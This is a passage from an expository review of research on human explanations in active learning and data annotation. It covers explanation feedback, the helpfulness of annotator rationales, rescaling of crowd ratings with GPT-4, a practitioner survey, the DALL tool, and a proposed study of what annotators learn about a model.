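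The explanation group could also comment on the model's reasons, and 142 of their 258 comments contained usable feedback. In 81 of these, people wanted to adjust a feature's weight, as in "Too much weight put into being married". Another 28 proposed removing a feature, adding one or reversing its effect. The rest ranked features against each other (12), described combinations of features (10), questioned the overall logic (6) or remarked that the explanations kept changing (5). People who saw predictions without explanations mostly commented on the person's job. The model trained only on the labels, so the experiment didn't test whether this feedback would have improved it.

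One participant wrote "not sure why females would be rated negatively". As with the clinic's scoring rule, explaining one prediction showed something about how the model behaved in general, because the same weight applied to every woman in the data, at least until the model retrained.

However, Ghai and colleagues didn't test whether participants could predict the model's decisions or name the people it tended to misjudge. The selector's bias towards difficult cases may even have misled participants. The late model was right about 80 per cent of the time on ordinary cases, but someone who saw only its least certain predictions could have thought it was little better than chance.

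### When a person does the selecting

Developers often read explanations to find a model's flaws and then collect more training data of the kind it handles badly. Nguyen and Ghose (2023) argue in *Are Good Explainers Secretly Human-in-the-Loop Active Learners?* that a developer who does this is acting as the selector in active learning, which chooses the examples to label next. Suppose a model labels two restaurant reviews as positive. One is "I love the food here!" and the other sarcastically mentions liking the food after a one-star rating. The explanation highlights the words that influenced the model, and the developer sees that the model missed the sarcasm. The developer then finds more sarcastic reviews, has people label them and retrains the model, which completes one round of active learning.

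If the two activities are equivalent, researchers can compare a developer who reads explanations with an automatic selector. To avoid paying for a study with real developers, Nguyen and Ghose replaced the developer with a formula. It looks for pairs of examples that have similar explanations but different predicted labels:

priority(i) = Σ similarity(i, j) × different(i, j)

The sum runs over the other examples j in a sample. The similarity depends on the words in both texts and their attribution scores, and "different" is 1 if the model gives the two examples different labels and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model labels review A positive and reviews B and C negative, and A's explanation has a similarity of 0.7 to B's and 0.8 to C's. A's priority is then 1.5, B's is 0.7 and C's is 0.8. The program then searches the unlabelled texts for those most like the high-priority examples.

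On a standard set of texts labelled for sentiment, this selector did better than random selection and two common forms of uncertainty sampling, neither of which was significantly better than random selection. The test used one dataset, one simple classifier and four runs, so the result is preliminary.

The formula is also a poor substitute for the developer in the restaurant example. The model gave both reviews the same label, so the pair would add nothing to either review's priority. The developer notices the problem because they understand sarcasm, but the formula can only find inconsistencies in the model's predictions. Nguyen and Ghose suggest other formulas for other kinds of surprise, and acknowledge that only a study with real users can show whether theirs is realistic. Such a study could also test what developers learn about the model while they search for examples.

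### How helpful human explanations are to a model

Researchers often treat annotators' explanations as the standard that a model's explanations should match. But two people can give different and equally good reasons for the same label, so a low overlap in wording doesn't show that either is wrong. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, instead measured whether explanations help a model choose the right answer. Their score adds two differences in accuracy:

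helpfulness = [A(trained with, tested with) − A(neither)] + [A(tested with only) − A(neither)]

Here "with" means that the model's input includes the human explanation. The table shows the results for T5-base, which Yao's active-learning system also used.

| Dataset | No explanations | In testing only | In training and testing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% | +0.59 |
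| CoS-E, newer version (common-sense questions) | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% | +0.20 |
| CoS-E, older version | 69.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% | +0.13 |
| e-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% | −0.16 |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense) | 88.0% | 52.7% | 94.9% | −0.28 |

A second model, BART-base, produced the same ranking. The CoS-E explanations had a reputation for being poor, but they still helped models trained with them.

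The score is negative for e-SNLI, although explanations removed about 80 per cent of the errors when the model had trained with them. The model already answered 90.7 per cent of those questions correctly, so it had little room to improve, and the gain was smaller than the drop that explanations caused when the model hadn't trained with them. Yao and colleagues suspect that negation caused the drop. People often explain a neutral or contradictory pair by writing what a sentence does not establish, and a model that hadn't trained on explanations may have misread this. The researchers advise annotators to avoid negations and counterexamples, but this may not be necessary for today's much stronger models.

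A high score may also mean that the explanations give away the answer. Annotators knew the answer when they wrote the explanations, and the ones in ECQA cover why each option is right or wrong. A model given these explanations can score 98.9 per cent by reading comprehension alone.

A model in ordinary use has no human-written explanations to read, so the more relevant test is whether training on them improves its answers when they are absent. On ECQA and the older version of CoS-E, a model trained with explanations and tested without them did worse than one that had never seen any, because it had learned to depend on them. Training the model to write an explanation along with its answer also lowered accuracy, from 57.2 to 51.3 per cent on ECQA and from 69.5 to 64.6 per cent on CoS-E. Human explanations can still improve a model, as Hancock and colleagues showed by turning them into rules,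 but the result depends heavily on how the system uses them.

### Using reasons to compare ratings

People also explain their judgements when they evaluate a model's answers. Suppose two recruiters read the same summary of a résumé, and both notice that it omits a professional qualification. One calls the omission minor and the other calls it major. Their reasons show that they found the same fault, even though their ratings differ.

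Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to put such ratings on a common scale in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*. Eight crowdworkers made 12,600 judgements of answers, mostly written by language models, to questions about news articles. They rated each answer as complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing everything, and gave a reason. GPT-4 then turned the intermediate ratings into scores from 0 to 100, using the article, the rating, the reason and a set of scoring rules. The rules deducted 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for a major one.

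Three experts applied the same rules to 145 of the judgements. The table shows how many points each method's scores were from the experts' average.

| Method | Minor omissions | Major omissions | All ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scores of 100, 70, 30 and 0 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 without the scoring rules | 15.6 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 with the scoring rules | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| Average of GPT-4's scores for each rating, with the rules | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |

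The method brought the scores closer to the experts' overall, mostly by finding better values for "minor" and "major". Individual reasons contributed little, since replacing every score with the average for its rating gave almost the same result (8.4 against 8.1 points). For major omissions, the original fixed scores were closer to the experts' than GPT-4's were, though the experts disagreed most about these.

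Agreement between the crowdworkers barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.32, where 1 means they rank the answers identically. Wadhwa and colleagues did not intend to remove real differences of opinion. The reasons as written may be more useful to a developer who wants to know a model's typical errors, because a score of 65 doesn't show what information is missing.

### Present practice

Romberg and colleagues ran their survey of active learning in language technology from December 2024 to January 2025. Of 120 respondents who had used a computational method to cope with a shortage of labelled data, 63 had tried active learning. In a similar survey in 2009, 20 per cent had used it to support annotation, though the two samples aren't directly comparable. Among those who hadn't tried it, 49 per cent cited a lack of expertise, 37 per cent the expected effort of setting it up and 32 per cent a lack of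 suitable tools. A quarter had never heard of it.

People who had used active learning most often struggled with hard-to-label examples, then with involving several annotators and choosing a model and selector. They also can't estimate the savings in advance. Romberg and colleagues, citing later work by Ghose and Nguyen, warn that active learning may do worse than random selection. Still, 28 of the 33 respondents who described a recent project would use active learning again. The questions were about running a project, so the answers don't show what the annotators learned from it.

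The future trend respondents named most often was having language models do some or all of the labelling. *Human Still Wins over LLM* once provided good evidence for relying on experts instead. In its simulations, a small model trained on a few hundred expert labels beat GPT-3.5 on medical, legal and educational tasks and roughly matched GPT-4 on most of them. Current language models are far more capable, so this result may no longer hold.

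*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model gives reasons and a person reviews them. The user starts with lists of phrases and rules for combining them. One list might contain expressions of support, such as "agree with", and another negations, such as "not". A rule could then label a negation followed by an expression of support as "against", as in "I do not agree with Smith being president". The program applies all the rules and selects for review the texts where a trained classifier is unsure, the rules disagree or no rule applies. For these, the language model suggests labels with reasons, more phrases for the lists and new rules, which the user can accept with one click.

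In the main test, 36 people with computer-science backgrounds used DALL or one of two older tools. On 370 restaurant reviews, DALL's final accuracy was similar to labelling by hand and to GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. On 10,000 short texts, DALL reached 85 per cent accuracy much faster than the alternatives. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already an old model, so the comparison doesn't show whether a person working with DALL would do better than a current model alone.

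In a further test with 18 people, the language model's suggestions made labelling faster and more accurate. Participants reported that they could often follow its suggestions and correct labels in batches. One said the model had helped with texts that were hard to classify. In Ghai's study, participants who knew little about the task were most easily led by a wrong prediction, so reviewers may be most likely to accept wrong suggestions on hard texts. Li and colleagues recognise the danger of over-reliance but didn't measure how often people accepted bad suggestions.

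In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), reviewers with more negative views of AI corrected more of its labels, including more that were already right. Reviewers also showed a weak tendency to save effort by reporting too few errors. If a model keeps learning from the labels people accept, their mistakes can reinforce its own. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) raised this concern about suggestions that change as people work, and found that annotators differed in the share of suggestions they accepted.

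### Testing what annotators learn about a model

Ghai and colleagues cite earlier work in which users formed better mental models of a learning system when it was made more transparent. But it is hard to find a study that measured how well annotators knew a particular model's bias or typical errors before and after they helped train it.

The closest studies didn't measure whether people learn how a particular model behaves. In *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026), students at two universities rated how much hair was visible in pictures of skin lesions. In a survey, 43 of them reported greater familiarity with ideas such as data quality, bias and fairness, and most recognised that personal interpretation affects labels. This general knowledge is useful, but a student couldn't learn from it which patients a particular model misdiagnoses.

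*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) tested people's skill at a labelling task before and after they did the work, but did not test them on any model's behaviour. Twenty-five annotators looked for techniques of social influence, such as pressure or flattery, in conversations. Each labelled 30 texts, then about 174 others, then the original 30 again. They became more confident and faster, taking 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6. The psychologists and communication experts also described more consequences of giving in to the influence, 3.27 per text instead of 2.28.

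Researchers could use the same design to test what people learn about a model. They would first ask recruiters to estimate how often the firm's model makes mistakes on several kinds of application, such as those with overlapping jobs, and what share of men and what share of women it would select for interview. They would then assign the recruiters at random to three groups. One group would label applications without seeing the model's answers, another would read and correct its explanations, and the third would spend the same time reading its measured error and acceptance rates. Afterwards, everyone would make the estimates again, and the researchers would compare the estimates with the measured behaviour of the final model.

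The group that never saw the model's answers would show how much people improve just by practising. The study should include some kinds of application that the model handles well, so that people can't score highly just by becoming more pessimistic about the model. A fourth group could correct randomly chosen applications, to test whether the selector's preference for difficult cases gives people a false impression. The researchers would also have to stop training the model before the final test, because otherwise people may describe mistakes that it no longer makes.

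Such a trial would need far more people than Ghai's. Suppose recruiters' estimates are off by varying amounts, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 points between two groups. The usual formula is:

n = 2 × 7.85 × 15² / 5²

This gives about 141 people per group, for the same 80 per cent power. With 12 per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more.

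### Whose explanations count

These studies drew on a narrow range of people. All of DALL's main participants had computer-science backgrounds. Wadhwa and colleagues chose their eight crowdworkers partly for the quality of their reasoning, which is sensible for a measurement but excludes people who express valid objections less well. Romberg and colleagues' survey received answers from 44 countries, but it was only in English, and Europe and universities were overrepresented.

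In a hiring system, recruiters would write the explanations that shape decisions about applicants. If most recruiters see an employment gap as a warning sign, their explanations will teach the model to do the same. An applicant who took time off to care for a parent might explain the gap very differently, but would have no opportunity to.

Inviting a wider range of people doesn't help if the system then discards what only a few of them notice. Markiewicz and colleagues studied conversations about influence on adolescents. They recruited adolescents, parents and teachers as well as experts, and one person from each group labelled every conversation. But when the researchers trained language models on the labels, they kept a technique only if at least two of the five annotators had identified it, or three in a stricter version. If only the adolescent recognised an attempt at manipulation, the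 researchers left it out of the training labels.
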